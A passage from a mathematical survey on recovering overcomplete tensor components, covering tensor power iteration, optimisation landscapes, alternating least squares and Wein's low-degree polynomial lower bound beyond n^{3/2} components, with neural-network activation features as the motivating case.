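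Feature directions in a trained network might easily violate the assumption about signs. Suppose every direction has the same small inner product $\rho$ with one unit vector $u$. Then $f(u)=r\rho^3$, which reaches 1 at $\rho=1/64$ when $r=262{,}144$. Inner products of this size are typical between random directions in 4096 dimensions, but with random directions the positive and negative cubes cancel. When all the inner products are positive, the cubes add up, so at $\rho=1/64$ the value of $f$ at $u$ is comparable to its value at the true components, and for any larger $\rho$ it is higher.

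The theorems also assume equal weights. For an activation tensor $\sum_j\kappa_ja_j^{\otimes3}$, the value of $f$ at $a_j$ is about $\kappa_j$, which is much smaller for features that rarely fire. The matrix $\sum_pT_p\otimes T_p$ contains the squares of the weights. If the common features have weight 1 and a rare one has weight 0.01, the rare one contributes 0.0001, while the cross terms among 10,000 common features have size about $10{,}000/262{,}144\approx0.04$. An algorithm would have to recover the common features and subtract them very accurately before it could detect the rare ones. Ding and colleagues do subtract components in rounds, but their proof that this works assumes equal weights.

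These algorithms tolerate much more noise than the algebraic methods above rank $n$, which depend on exact matrix ranks. Ge and Ma allow any error whose $n\times n^2$ flattening has norm at most $1/(10\log n)$, about 0.012 at $n=4096$. In the result of Ma and colleagues, the squared distance between the output and the true components grows in proportion to this norm. For independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each entry, the norm is about $\sigma n$, but a sum-of-squares bound on the noise lets them replace it with $\sigma n^{3/4}$, up to logarithms. At $n=4096$, this raises the tolerable $\sigma$ from the order of $1/4096$ to the order of $1/512$. A single component contributes about $1/262{,}144$ to each entry, so the noise in an entry can be hundreds of times larger than any one component's contribution. The errors in a tensor estimated from activations are not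 independent across entries, so these figures are only a rough guide to how accurate the estimate would have to be.

For generic components the approach fails at the start, because the maxima of $f$ need not be near the components. For two unit vectors 20 degrees apart, the sum of the two cubes is $1+\cos^3 20^\circ\approx1.83$ at either vector and $2\cos^3 10^\circ\approx1.91$ halfway between them, so the maximum lies between the components. In an extreme case, all the components are copies of one vector with tiny independent perturbations. Such components are generic, and for small $r$ the tensor determines them, but $f$ has one large peak near the common vector, which the perturbations barely affect. Kothari and colleagues give this as the reason the strategy fails even in the smoothed model, where the components are arbitrary vectors, each perturbed by a small amount of random noise.

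Ma and colleagues handled smoothed components for fourth-order tensors, but for third-order tensors they left even $r=n^{1.01}$ open. The later algebraic algorithms of Koiran and of Kothari and colleagues do not settle this case, because they only reach ranks up to a constant multiple of $n$, which is below $n^{1.01}$ for large $n$.

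## Tensor power iteration and the landscape of nonconvex objectives

The sum-of-squares and spectral algorithms that reach $n^{3/2}$ random components need too much time or memory for a layer of 4096 neurons. A much cheaper way to find the peaks of the cubic form $f(x)=\sum_j(a_j\cdot x)^3$ is to start at some point on the unit sphere and move uphill. Tensor power iteration does this by repeating one update:

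$$x\;\leftarrow\;\frac{\sum_j (a_j\cdot x)^2a_j}{\big|\sum_j (a_j\cdot x)^2a_j\big|}.$$

The $i$-th entry of the sum is $\sum_{k,l}T_{ikl}x_kx_l$, so we can compute the sum from the tensor in about $n^3$ operations without knowing the components. The sum is also a third of the gradient of $f$, so the update is a gradient step of infinite length. For the cumulant tensor $K$, the sum is the average of $(x\cdot z)^2z$ over the mean-centered activations $z$, which takes about $Nn$ operations to compute.

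If the components are perpendicular, the update squares each overlap $a_j\cdot x$ and then rescales. Suppose $x$ starts with overlaps 0.8 and 0.6 on two components. The ratio of the overlaps grows from 4/3 to 16/9 after one update and to about 100 after four, by which time $x$ has nearly reached the first component.

### Signal and noise in one update

With more random components than dimensions, the other components disturb the update. Suppose $x$ has overlap $t$ with $a_1$ and is otherwise unrelated to the components. Before rescaling, the update gives

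$$t^2a_1+\sum_{j\ge2}(a_j\cdot x)^2a_j .$$

Each $(a_j\cdot x)^2$ is about $1/n$. The sum therefore adds up about $r$ vectors of length $1/n$ in random directions, and its length is about $\sqrt r/n$. While this noise is longer than the signal $t^2$, rescaling divides by about $\sqrt r/n$, and the new overlap is

$$\frac{t^2}{\sqrt r/n}=t\cdot\frac{t}{\sqrt r/n}.$$

The overlap grows if $t$ exceeds $\sqrt r/n$ and shrinks otherwise.

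A random start in 4096 dimensions has overlap about $1/64\approx0.016$ with a given component, which is enough for $r$ up to about $n$. The required overlap rises to about 0.06 at $r=65{,}536$ and 0.125 at $r=n^{3/2}=262{,}144$.

Power iteration progresses quickly from a start above the threshold. At $r=65{,}536$, a start with overlap 0.125 reaches 0.24, 0.69 and 0.99 in three successive updates. A start with overlap 0.03 falls to 0.014 in one update, which is no better than a random direction.

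These figures omit constants that matter here. The average of $(a_j\cdot x)^4$ is about $3/n^2$, so the norm of the noise is about $\sqrt{3r}/n$, not $\sqrt r/n$. But $x$ only needs to be close to one of the $r$ components, and the largest of $r$ random overlaps is about four times the typical one. With both corrections, a random start at $n=4096$ should work up to roughly 22,000 components, or 5.5 per dimension.

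Restarting many times helps only a little. By the same estimate, about one random start in a few million would exceed the threshold for some component at $r=65{,}536$, but fewer than one in $10^{37}$ would at $r=262{,}144$.

Unequal weights raise the threshold for rare features. If $a_1$ has a hundredth of the weight of the other components, the signal is 100 times weaker and the required overlap is 100 times larger. At $r=4096$ the required overlap would be about 1.6, but unit vectors can have an overlap of at most 1, so even an iteration started exactly at the rare direction would drift away from it.

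### Guarantees for a good start

Anandkumar, Ge and Janzamin (2014), in *Guaranteed Non-Orthogonal Tensor Decomposition via Alternating Rank-1 Updates*, proved that power iteration converges when the components are random, $r$ grows more slowly than $n^{3/2}$ and the iteration starts close to a component. The result also requires the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest to be at most of order $\min(\sqrt n,\, n^{3/2}/r)$. Ignoring constants, for $n=4096$ this allows a ratio of 64 at $r=4096$ and 4 at $r=65{,}536$.

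The iteration stops slightly away from the component because, even at $a_1$ itself, the update adds the noise $\sum_{j\ge2}(a_j\cdot a_1)^2a_j$, which leaves an error of about $\sqrt r/n$. Anandkumar and colleagues remove this error with a second procedure that subtracts the estimated contributions of the other components from each update. The true components are fixed points of the corrected update, but the correction needs an estimate of every component.

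*Analyzing Tensor Power Method Dynamics in Overcomplete Regime* (Anandkumar, Ge and Janzamin, 2014) later weakened the requirement on the starting vector to nearly match the signal-to-noise estimate. It assumes an initial overlap of at least $n^\beta\sqrt r/n$ for some constant $\beta>0$, weights within a constant factor of each other, and again $r$ growing more slowly than $n^{3/2}$. Under these assumptions, the overlap is close to 1 after about $\log\log n$ updates.

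The proof becomes harder at the second update, because $x$ then depends on all the components and the noise terms are no longer independent of it. For Gaussian components, however, each update reveals only a few linear combinations of their coordinates. The remaining randomness can be treated as fresh, and $\log\log n$ updates reveal very little of the total.

The error in the tensor, measured as the largest value the error tensor takes on unit vectors, must be smaller than the initial signal. At the threshold that signal is only about $r/n^2$, or 0.004 for $r=65{,}536$.

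The required overlap $\sqrt r/n$ reaches 1 only at $r=n^2$, so the estimate itself does not break down at $r=n^{3/2}$. The practical difficulty is finding a good starting vector. For $r$ up to a constant multiple of $n$, Anandkumar and colleagues take the top singular vectors of a random weighted sum of the tensor's slices. The number of sums needed before a single component dominates is $r$ raised to a power proportional to $(r/n)^2$, so the method is polynomial only while $r/n$ stays bounded. At $r=16n$, the exponent is 256 times as large as at $r=n$.

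Data samples can also serve as starting points. In the mixture model of the second paper, each sample is a single component plus noise, and its overlap with that component can exceed the threshold even when the noise is much longer than the component. An activation, however, combines many features. If 40 are equally strong, its overlap with each is about $1/\sqrt{40}\approx0.16$, which is above the threshold even at $r=n^{3/2}$. But the 40 features compete with one another, a case the theorem does not cover.

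### The order-4 landscape

Studying the landscape of the objective, meaning its peaks, valleys and saddle points, helps explain where a search could get stuck. The best result for overcomplete tensors concerns the fourth-order form $g(x)=\sum_j(a_j\cdot x)^4$. Near a component, $g$ is about 1. With $r$ components in $n$ dimensions, its average over the unit sphere is about $3r/n^2$, which is 0.047 for 262,144 components in 4096 dimensions.

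Ge and Ma (2017), in *On the Optimization Landscape of Tensor Decompositions*, studied the region where $g$ exceeds this average by at least a constant times $\sqrt{r/n^3}$. They proved that for random components the region contains exactly $2r$ local maxima, one near each $a_j$ and one near each $-a_j$, so noisy gradient ascent that starts there finds a component in polynomial time. The result holds for $r$ from about $n\log^2n$ up to $n^2$ divided by a power of $\log n$.

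The proof counts maxima with the Kac-Rice formula, which integrates over the sphere the density of points where the gradient vanishes and the surface curves downward. The expected number of maxima that lie in the region but far from every component is much less than 1, so with high probability there are none. A separate argument shows that there is exactly one maximum near each component.

Random starts almost always miss the region, even though it includes points that are barely better than average. At 262,144 components, its edge lies above the average by about 0.002 times the unspecified constant, while the value at a random point has a standard deviation of only 0.0003. If the constant is 1, the edge is more than six standard deviations above the average. The fraction of the sphere inside the region shrinks faster than any power of $n$.

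Ge and Ma conjecture that a fixed number of gradient steps, each of optimal length, would move a random starting point into the region. They also leave open whether spurious maxima exist outside it.

Earlier work had suggested that about $\log n$ updates of tensor power iteration would be enough. In *Lower Bounds for the Convergence of Tensor Power Iteration*, Wu and Zhou (2022) proved that order-4 power iteration from a random start, for $r$ between $n^{3/2}$ and $n^2$, finds no component within about $r^{2/3}/n$ updates, up to logarithmic factors. The number of updates needed therefore grows like a power of $n$. The bound is weak at realistic sizes, since $r^{2/3}/n$ is at most 16 for $n=4096$.

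The iteration is slow because, at even orders, the update has a component along $x$ itself that does not average to zero. For the order-4 update, $\sum_j(a_j\cdot x)^3a_j$, this component is about $3r/n^2$, and the random part is about $\sqrt{n/r}$ times as large. Each update therefore turns $x$ only slightly, by about 9 degrees at $r=262{,}144$. At order 3 the component along $x$ averages to zero, so it does not hold $x$ near its starting point. Wu and Zhou leave odd orders open.

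Wu and Zhou also proved that $g$ rises by about $20/n$ with each update, for any fixed number of updates. The edge of Ge and Ma's region is a constant times $\sqrt{r/n^3}$ above the average, so at this rate the iteration would need a number of updates proportional to $\sqrt{r/n}/20$. This number grows with $n$, so no fixed number of updates is enough in the limit. For $n=4096$, however, $\sqrt{r/n}/20$ is only 0.4 at $r=262{,}144$, so a few updates might be enough. Wu and Zhou's simulations suggest that power iteration eventually succeeds for $r$ well below $n^2$, but they have no proof. Their theorem does not settle Ge and Ma's conjecture, because the conjecture allows a better choice of step length.

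Even a complete proof would not extend the range of fast recovery, because polynomial-time algorithms for fourth-order tensors already handle about $n^2$ random components, the counterpart of $n^{3/2}$ for third-order tensors. Ge and Ma believe that their techniques extend to third-order tensors, but their theorem covers only fourth-order ones.

### Gradient descent with extra components

Another approach is to fit all the components at once, using gradient descent to adjust $m$ vectors so that the sum of their rank-one terms matches the tensor. With $m=r$, gradient descent often gets stuck at a poor local minimum, even when the components are perpendicular. Neural networks are easier to train when they have more parameters than they need, so theorists have asked whether $m>r$ helps here too.

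*Beyond Lazy Training for Over-parameterized Tensor Decomposition* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) first considers lazy training, in which the vectors barely move from their starting positions. Small movements of $m$ vectors can change the sum of their rank-one terms in at most $nm$ independent ways, but a third-order tensor has on the order of $n^3$ free entries. Fitting even one random rank-one term therefore takes on the order of $n^2$ vectors, or about 17 million at $n=4096$.

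Wang and colleagues then show that, for a fixed accuracy at order 3, a modified gradient descent with small starting vectors and occasional restarts of one vector needs only about $r^{7.5}\log n$ vectors. They need the restarts because bad local minima exist even when $m$ is much larger than $r$. The bound applies when $r$ is much smaller than $n$, and it exceeds 17 million at $r=10$. The result guarantees only that the sum matches the tensor, so the fitted vectors may differ from the true components.

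In *Understanding Deflation Process in Over-parametrized Tensor Decomposition*, Ge, Ren and colleagues (2021) decompose a fourth-order tensor with orthogonal components using a modified gradient flow, which recovers the large components first and the small ones later. While the fitted vectors are short, the tensor they form is negligible compared with the target, and each vector moves much as it would under power iteration. The extra vectors therefore act like random starts run in parallel. If the same holds for overcomplete tensors, the overlap threshold $\sqrt r/n$ would apply to each vector in the early phase, and adding vectors would help about as much as restarting power iteration.

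### Alternating least squares

In practice, people mostly decompose tensors by alternating least squares, which dates from 1970. It treats the three lists of vectors in $\sum_ja_j\otimes b_j\otimes c_j$ as separate unknowns. When two lists are fixed, finding the best third list is an ordinary least-squares problem, so the algorithm solves for each list in turn and repeats. Power iteration is the version that updates one vector at a time. Solving for a whole list accounts for the overlaps between components, so the true components are fixed points, without the error of size $\sqrt r/n$ that power iteration leaves.

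The convergence theory for alternating least squares covers much less than the range in which people use it. In *Convergence of the Alternating Least Squares Algorithm for CP Tensor Decompositions*, Hu, Iwen and colleagues (2025) prove that for third-order tensors of rank $r$ with equal weights, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round, provided that the initial error and every inner product between two components of the same list are below a small constant times $1/r^2$. They describe their analysis as applicable to tensors of any rank, but this condition excludes overcomplete ones, because vectors whose inner products are all below $1/r^2$ are linearly independent, so $r$ is at most the dimension $n$. For random directions in 4096 dimensions, whose inner products are typically about $1/64$, the condition limits $r$ to about 8 even with the constant set to 1.

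Convergence from random starts has been proved only for a modified algorithm. Sharan and Valiant (2017) prove in *Orthogonalized ALS* that it converges to all the components when $r$ grows more slowly than $n^{1/4}$, which is 8 at $n=4096$. Their proof requires periodically re-randomizing the estimates that have not yet converged.

*Revisit CP Tensor Decomposition* (Tang, 2026) gives optimal error bounds for noisy tensors of general rank, assuming a suitable initialization. Its proposed initialization method uses simultaneous diagonalization, which by itself cannot separate more than $n$ components.

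*Newton's Method for CP Decomposition* (Tuller, Ballard and colleagues, 2026) reports that alternating least squares becomes very slow when components are nearly parallel. The Gauss-Newton method, which approximates the second derivatives, slows down when the fit leaves a large residual, for instance because the tensor is noisy or the chosen $r$ is too small. Noise and too small an $r$ would both be likely for activations, where $r$ is unknown. Newton's method with exact second derivatives stays fast near a solution but is often slower to get there, so the paper's algorithm starts with Gauss-Newton and switches to Newton's method later. These results give no guarantee for overcomplete tensors.

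### Failed searches and hard problems

Power iteration can fail on a problem that another method solves easily. For a third-order tensor with $n^{1.2}$ random components and large $n$, a random start has almost no chance of exceeding the threshold, yet the spectral algorithm of Ding and colleagues recovers the components in polynomial time. It uses a spectral step to find a starting point and only then iterates locally.

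Adding parameters to the search can also help, even without a spectral step. In tensor principal component analysis, the goal is to find a single rank-one term hidden in Gaussian noise. For tensors of order $k$, spectral and sum-of-squares methods need about $n^{k/2}$ samples, and theorists conjectured that gradient methods need at least on the order of $n^{k-1}$. *Near-Optimal Tensor PCA via Normalized Stochastic Gradient Ascent with Overparameterization* (2025) refutes the conjecture with overparameterized gradient algorithms that need fewer samples.

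Wein draws the same lesson from earlier work on this problem and on finding hidden cliques in random graphs, where the choice of objective mattered a great deal. Proving that one natural objective has a bad landscape would rule out local search on that objective, but local search on a different one might still succeed. This is one reason Wein studies low-degree polynomials, a class that includes spectral methods and many iterative ones, instead of a particular landscape.

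## The proof that low-degree polynomials fail beyond n^{3/2}

Wein proves that, beyond $n^{3/2}$ random components, no low-degree polynomial in the tensor entries estimates a component better than a blind guess.

### Polynomials as algorithms

A low-degree polynomial estimator is a polynomial in the tensor entries whose value estimates an unknown number, such as one coordinate of a component. "Low" usually means a degree of about $\log n$.

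Several familiar methods nearly have this form. For example, each update of tensor power iteration multiplies the tensor by two copies of the current vector. Without the rescaling, $t$ updates from a fixed starting vector therefore give polynomials of degree $2^t-1$ in the tensor entries, or degree 7 after three updates.

Wein (2025) explains in *Computational Complexity of Statistics* that spectral methods are the reason for using degree $\log n$. Suppose the entries of a symmetric $4096\times4096$ matrix $M$ are simple polynomials in the data, and we want to know whether all its eigenvalues lie between $-1$ and $1$ or one of them equals 1.1. The trace of $M^{88}$, which is the sum of the 88th powers of the eigenvalues, is at most 4096 in the first case and at least $1.1^{88}\approx4390$ in the second. This polynomial of degree 88 in the entries of $M$ therefore distinguishes the two cases,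 and the power needed grows like $\log n$.

Degree also serves as a rough measure of computing time. A polynomial of degree $D$ in the tensor entries has $n^{O(D)}$ terms, so evaluating it term by term takes about that many steps. The usual heuristic assumes the converse, that an algorithm with this running time can do no better than polynomials of degree about $D$. Under this heuristic, if for some constant $c>0$ all polynomials of degree $n^c$ fail on a problem, then solving it takes time exponential in a power of $n$.

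The polynomials can have any real coefficients, including ones that no program could compute. A proof that all polynomials of a given degree fail therefore also covers polynomials that no one could evaluate.

### Recovering the largest component

Wein studies the tensor

$$T=(1+\delta)\,a_1^{\otimes3}+\sum_{j=2}^{r}a_j^{\otimes3},$$

where every coordinate of every $a_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independently, and $\delta>0$ is a constant. The components have length $\sqrt n$, not 1, so each rank-one term has entries $\pm1$. The task is to recover $a_1$, the component with the slightly larger weight.

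The extra weight distinguishes $a_1$ from the other components. If all the weights were equal, the best estimate of the first coordinate of $a_1$ from $T$ would be an average over all $r$ components, which is close to zero. The spectral algorithms of Hopkins and colleagues and of Ding and colleagues use a random vector to single out a component, but a fixed polynomial is deterministic and cannot do this.

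Largest component recovery is no harder than a natural version of full decomposition. Suppose an algorithm could decompose every tensor whose components are random sign vectors and whose weights lie between 1 and $1+\delta$, and could report the weights. Running it on $T$ and keeping the component with the largest weight would give $a_1$. So if no fast algorithm can find $a_1$, none can decompose all such tensors and report their weights.

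Success means a small mean squared error. Write $a_{11}$ for the first coordinate of $a_1$ and define

$$\mathrm{MMSE}_{\le D}=\inf_{\deg f\le D}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(f(T)-a_{11})^2\big],$$

where the average runs over the random components. One coordinate is enough because all coordinates behave alike. The constant polynomial $f=0$ has error 1, so a value near 1 means that degree $D$ is useless, and a value near 0 means almost perfect recovery.

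For degree 1 we can compute the answer exactly. Since $a_{j2}^2=1$, the entry $T_{122}$ is the sum of the first coordinates of all the components, with $a_{11}$ multiplied by $1+\delta$. The entries $T_{1ii}$ all have this same value, and apart from the entries that symmetry makes equal to them, no other entry is correlated with $a_{11}$. The best linear estimator is a multiple of $T_{122}$, and

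$$\mathrm{MMSE}_{\le1}=1-\frac{(1+\delta)^2}{(1+\delta)^2+r-1}.$$

With $\delta=0.1$ and $r=65{,}536$, this is about $1-0.00002$.

Wein's theorem describes what happens at higher degrees when $r$ grows like $n^\alpha$.

- If $\alpha<3/2$, there is a constant $C$ such that $\mathrm{MMSE}_{\le C\log n}$ tends to 0.
- If $\alpha>3/2$, there is a constant $c>0$ such that $\mathrm{MMSE}_{\le n^c}$ tends to 1.

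Below the threshold, polynomials of degree of order $\log n$ are enough, and above it even polynomials whose degree grows like a power of $n$ fail. For tensors of any fixed order $k\ge3$, the threshold is $n^{k/2}$. When $k$ is even, $a_1$ and $-a_1$ give the same tensor, so the positive result also gives the polynomial the tensor of order $k-1$ to determine the sign.

Low mean squared error is a slightly stricter requirement than recovery. A polynomial could be accurate on almost every tensor but enormous on a few rare ones, so its mean squared error would be large even though rounding its value to a sign would nearly always give the right answer. In the survey, Wein acknowledges that lower bounds of this type do not exclude such polynomials.

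### Detection is easy far beyond the threshold

Before this theorem, there was essentially no evidence on whether $n^{3/2}$ is a real barrier for random tensors. Proofs that recovery is hard usually start from detection, the task of telling data with a hidden structure from pure noise. A method that finds the structure can normally also detect it, so if detection is hard, recovery is hard too.

For random tensors this route is closed, because detection is easy. An entry of $T$ with three different indices is a sum of about $r$ random signs, so it has mean 0 and variance about $r$, and different entries are uncorrelated. The natural noise for comparison is a tensor of independent Gaussian entries with the same variance. To tell the two apart, consider the product

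$$T_{123}\,T_{145}\,T_{246}\,T_{356},$$

in which each of the six indices appears twice. For Gaussian noise its average is zero. For $T$, the terms in which all four factors come from the same component equal 1, because every sign appears squared, and there are $r$ of them, so the average is about $r$. Now add up this product over all choices of six indices. The sum has mean of order $rn^6$ under $T$, while under Gaussian noise its standard deviation is of order $r^2n^3$. The ratio is $n^3/r$, so this polynomial of degree 4 distinguishes the two whenever $r$ is well below $n^3$. This limit is far beyond the range in which the tensor determines its components.

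Detection is easy in this problem but recovery seems hard, a situation called a detection-recovery gap. The standard methods for proving lower bounds against low-degree polynomials, sum-of-squares programs and statistical query algorithms (which use only approximate averages over the data) don't work when there is such a gap. Most reductions from the problem of finding a hidden clique in a random graph don't work either.

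Tensor principal component analysis looks similar but is much easier to analyse. For a third-order tensor with a hidden unit vector and noise of variance 1 per entry, the known fast algorithms need a signal of strength about $n^{3/4}$, and even detecting a weaker signal is hard. *Low-degree estimation thresholds in planted hypergraphs and tensor PCA* (2026) extends the lower bound for estimation to a broad class of hidden vectors. For order 3, the signal strength below which polynomials of degree $D$ provably fail is proportional to $D^{-1/4}$, so polynomials of higher degree may succeed with a somewhat weaker signal.

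An earlier method by Tselil Schramm and Wein proves recovery lower bounds in some problems where detection is easy, but it requires the data to be a signal plus noise with independent entries. In $T$, the sum of the other $r-1$ rank-one terms hides $a_1$, and the entries of that sum depend on one another, so Wein needed a new proof.

*Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) gives another route for problems with such gaps. It converts an efficient recovery method into a test that almost never makes one of the two possible kinds of error. If low-degree polynomials correctly predict the difficulty of testing, even a mild bound on low-degree tests rules out such a test, and therefore rules out recovery by any efficient algorithm. Wein's theorem does not need this assumption, but it covers only polynomials.

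### Why polynomials succeed below the threshold

The polynomial that recovers $a_1$ below the threshold multiplies many copies of $T$ together and sums over shared indices. A small example with three copies is

$$\frac1{n^4}\sum_{a,b,c,d}T_{1ab}\,T_{acd}\,T_{bcd}.$$

The index 1 appears once, and every other index appears in two copies. If we write each copy as its sum of rank-one terms and expand the product, we get one term for each way of assigning a component to each copy. When all three copies are assigned component $j$, every sign except $a_{j1}$ appears squared, so the term equals $a_{j1}$ times the cube of the component's weight.

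With $D$ copies connected in a similar way, these uniform choices add up to $(1+\delta)^D a_{11}$ plus the sum of the other first coordinates, which has size about $\sqrt r$. For the $a_{11}$ term to dominate, $(1+\delta)^D$ must be much larger than $\sqrt r$, which requires $D$ of order $\log n$. With $\delta=0.1$ and $r=65{,}536$, the two sizes are equal at $D\approx58$.

The threshold comes from the mixed choices, in which different copies choose different components. If two connected copies choose components $i$ and $j$, summing over their shared index gives $(a_i\cdot a_j)/n$, which has size about $1/\sqrt n$. There are $(3D-1)/2$ connections. Suppose every copy chooses a different component. There are about $r^D$ ways to do this, each contributing a product of size $n^{-(3D-1)/4}$ with a random sign. The squares of these contributions add up to

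$$r^D\,n^{-(3D-1)/2}=\sqrt n\,\Big(\frac{r}{n^{3/2}}\Big)^{D}.$$

This is negligible when $r$ is below $n^{3/2}$ by a fixed power of $n$ and $D$ is of order $\log n$, but above $n^{3/2}$ it grows with every copy added.

The pattern of connections matters because copies can also be assigned components in groups. Consider a chain of blocks, each joined to its two neighbours by a single connection. If each block is assigned its own component, it contributes a factor of $r$ for the choice of component and only $1/n$ for its connections. The squares then add up to a power of $r/n$, and the method fails once $r$ exceeds $n$. Such a chain amounts to repeated multiplication by an $n\times n$ matrix, whose rank cannot exceed $n$.

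To prevent this, Wein connects the copies as an expander, a graph in which every set of at most half the vertices has many edges leaving it. The construction starts from a graph with three edges at each vertex. Disconnecting this graph requires removing at least three edges, and the number of edges leaving such a set is at least 0.08 times its size. With this graph, every additional group of copies loses at least the factor $n^{3/2}$ that a single copy loses, up to powers of $\log n$. Wein also requires all the summed indices to be distinct, which simplifies the proof.

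The resulting mean squared error is at most $r/n^2$, up to powers of $\log n$. For $r=n^{1.4}$ this is about $n^{-0.6}$ per coordinate, so rounding the estimates to signs gets at most about $n^{0.4}$ of the $n$ coordinates wrong. Evaluating the polynomial term by term takes $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps, which is slower than the polynomial-time algorithms already known in this range. The positive half of the theorem is useful because it shows that low-degree polynomials succeed below $n^{3/2}$. If they failed there too, their failure above $n^{3/2}$ would be little evidence that the problem is hard.

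### The lower bound

The lower bound works with a correlation instead of an error. Multiplying a polynomial $f$ by the best constant shows that

$$\mathrm{MMSE}_{\le D}=1-\mathrm{Corr}_{\le D}^2,\qquad \mathrm{Corr}_{\le D}=\sup_{\deg f\le D}\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(T)\,a_{11}]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f(T)^2]}},$$

so the goal is to prove that the correlation tends to zero.

The exact formula for this supremum contains the inverse of a matrix $P$ whose entries are the averages of products of two monomials in $T$. Because the entries of $T$ depend on each other, $P$ is complicated and nobody has a usable formula for its inverse. Wein avoids the inverse by rewriting the polynomial in terms of the hidden signs.

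Substituting the definition of $T$ turns $f(T)$ into a polynomial $g$ in the $nr$ independent hidden signs $a_{ji}$. Each product of distinct signs has mean square 1, and any two different products are orthogonal, so the average of $f(T)^2$ is the sum of the squared coefficients of $g$. Since $g$ depends linearly on $f$, their coefficient vectors satisfy $\hat g=M\hat f$ for an explicit matrix $M$.

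**The left inverse.** The numerator is also linear in the coefficients: $\mathbb{E}[f(T)a_{11}]=c^\top\hat f$ for a vector $c$. Suppose we find a matrix $M^+$ with $M^+M=I$, that is, a rule for reading off the coefficients of $f$ from those of $g$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[f(T)a_{11}]=c^\top M^+\hat g\le\|c^\top M^+\|\,\|\hat g\|,$$

and since $\|\hat g\|=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f(T)^2]}$, the correlation is at most $\|c^\top M^+\|$. Any left inverse gives a valid bound, so the task is to choose one that is simple and gives a good bound.

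At degree 1, a good left inverse is easy to find. Let $T_I$ be the entry of $T$ whose indices form the set $I$, and let $f_I$ be its coefficient. When the weights are all about 1, $f_I$ appears in $g$ once for each of the $r$ components. Recovering $f_I$ by averaging these $r$ copies gives $\|c^\top M^+\|=1/\sqrt r$, which agrees with the exact degree-1 calculation. Using a single copy would also give a valid left inverse, but the bound would be 1, which is trivial.

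At degree 2, products of entries get in each other's way. Take $T_{234}T_{235}$. If component 7 supplies the first factor and component 8 the second, the result is a product of six different signs:

$$a_{72}\,a_{73}\,a_{74}\;a_{82}\,a_{83}\,a_{85}.$$

No other monomial of degree at most 2 in $T$ produces this product, so the product's coefficient in $g$ directly gives the coefficient of $T_{234}T_{235}$. But when the same component supplies both factors, the signs with indices 2 and 3 square to 1, leaving $a_{j4}a_{j5}$, which looks like a contribution from the entry $T_{45}$ of the second-order tensor. To read off the coefficient of $T_{45}$, we first have to subtract what $T_{234}T_{235}$ contributed.

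This recursion works at every degree. It reads off the coefficients of the highest-degree monomials, subtracts their contributions, and repeats at the next lower degree. Each monomial corresponds to a hypergraph with one set of indices for each factor. A subtraction step replaces several of these sets with their symmetric difference, the set of indices that appear in an odd number of them. In the example, $\{2,3,4\}$ and $\{2,3,5\}$ become $\{4,5\}$.

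The recursion assigns a number $v_S$ to each hypergraph $S$, and the bound becomes

$$\mathrm{Corr}_{\le D}^2\le\sum_{S}\frac{v_S^2}{r^{d}}\qquad\text{approximately, when all weights are close to 1,}$$

where $d$ is the number of sets in $S$. There are about $r^d$ ways to assign different components to the $d$ factors, and averaging over them gives the factor $1/r^d$, as it did at degree 1.

The proof needs the cancellations in the recursion, because bounding the terms one at a time gives a bound that is far too large. For example, the average of $T_1T_{234}^2a_{11}$, where $T_1$ is the entry $T_{122}$ from before, is about $r$, because $T_{234}^2$ averages about $r$. If $v_S$ were this large for the monomial $T_1T_{234}^2$, each such monomial would add $r^2/r^3=1/r$ to the bound. Replacing $\{2,3,4\}$ by other sets of three indices gives about $n^3/6$ such monomials, which together would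 add $n^3/(6r)$. A correlation is never more than 1, so the bound would be useless for every $r$ below $n^3/6$.

The recursion removes this contribution. The factor $T_{234}^2$ is nearly constant, so the monomial has almost the same information as $T_1$ alone. Subtracting what $T_1$ accounts for removes another $r$, and $v_S$ is exactly zero for equal weights.

Wein proves that cancellations like this happen in general. Unrolling the recursion expresses $v_S$ as a signed sum over sequences of steps that reduce $S$ to smaller and smaller hypergraphs. Some steps delete sets, as when the two copies of $\{2,3,4\}$ cancel. Call a sequence bad if, for some component, the last thing that happens to it is a deletion. Each bad sequence is paired with another by moving that deletion into a step of its own, or by merging it with the next step if it already has its own. The two terms in a pair have the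 same magnitude, and their signs are opposite because one sequence has one more step than the other, so they cancel. The remaining sequences give $|v_S|\le(3d^2)^d$, with no factor of $r$ or $n$.

**The count.** It remains to count the hypergraphs. The value $v_S$ is zero unless index 1 appears an odd number of times in $S$ and every other index an even number of times. With $d$ sets of at most three indices, there is room for at most $(3d-1)/2$ other indices, so there are about $n^{(3d-1)/2}$ such hypergraphs. Leaving out factors that depend only on $d$ and $D$,

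$$\mathrm{Corr}_{\le D}^2\lesssim\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{n^{(3d-1)/2}}{r^d}=\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\Big(\frac{n^{3/2}}{r}\Big)^{d}.$$

When $r$ is sufficiently far above $n^{3/2}$, the sum is at most 1 and the correlation tends to zero. Each factor of $T$ adds a choice among $r$ components and uses three indices, each shared with another factor. These counts give the ratio between $r$ and $n^{3/2}$, both here and in the expander-shaped polynomial.

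### Lower-order tensors and equal weights

Low-degree polynomials fail beyond $n^{3/2}$ components even when they can use the lower-order tensors $\sum_j\lambda_ja_j$ and $\sum_j\lambda_ja_j^{\otimes2}$ as well as $\sum_j\lambda_ja_j^{\otimes3}$, where the $\lambda_j$ are the weights. This is close to the situation with activations, where we can also estimate the mean and the covariance. For an on-off feature that is on with small probability $p$, the mean, variance and third cumulant of its coefficient are all approximately $p$, so the first three cumulants of the activations have nearly this form. The mean and the covariance therefore probably do not help low-degree polynomials beyond $n^{3/2}$ random directions.

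The lower bound also holds when the weights differ and the polynomial is given their values. The polynomial then has to estimate the component with the largest weight. If the smallest weight is a fraction $\lambda_{\min}$ of the largest, the proof requires $1/\lambda_{\min}^2$ times as many components. Some increase is reasonable, because weak components interfere less.

The theorem doesn't cover the model in which all weights are exactly equal, which most of the algorithms assume. A method that relied on exactly equal weights could in principle work at higher ranks. Wein suggests two ways to close this gap. One is to show that it is hard to distinguish a random tensor with $r$ components from one with $r+1$. The other is to keep the weights equal and give the polynomial a small amount of side information about one component.

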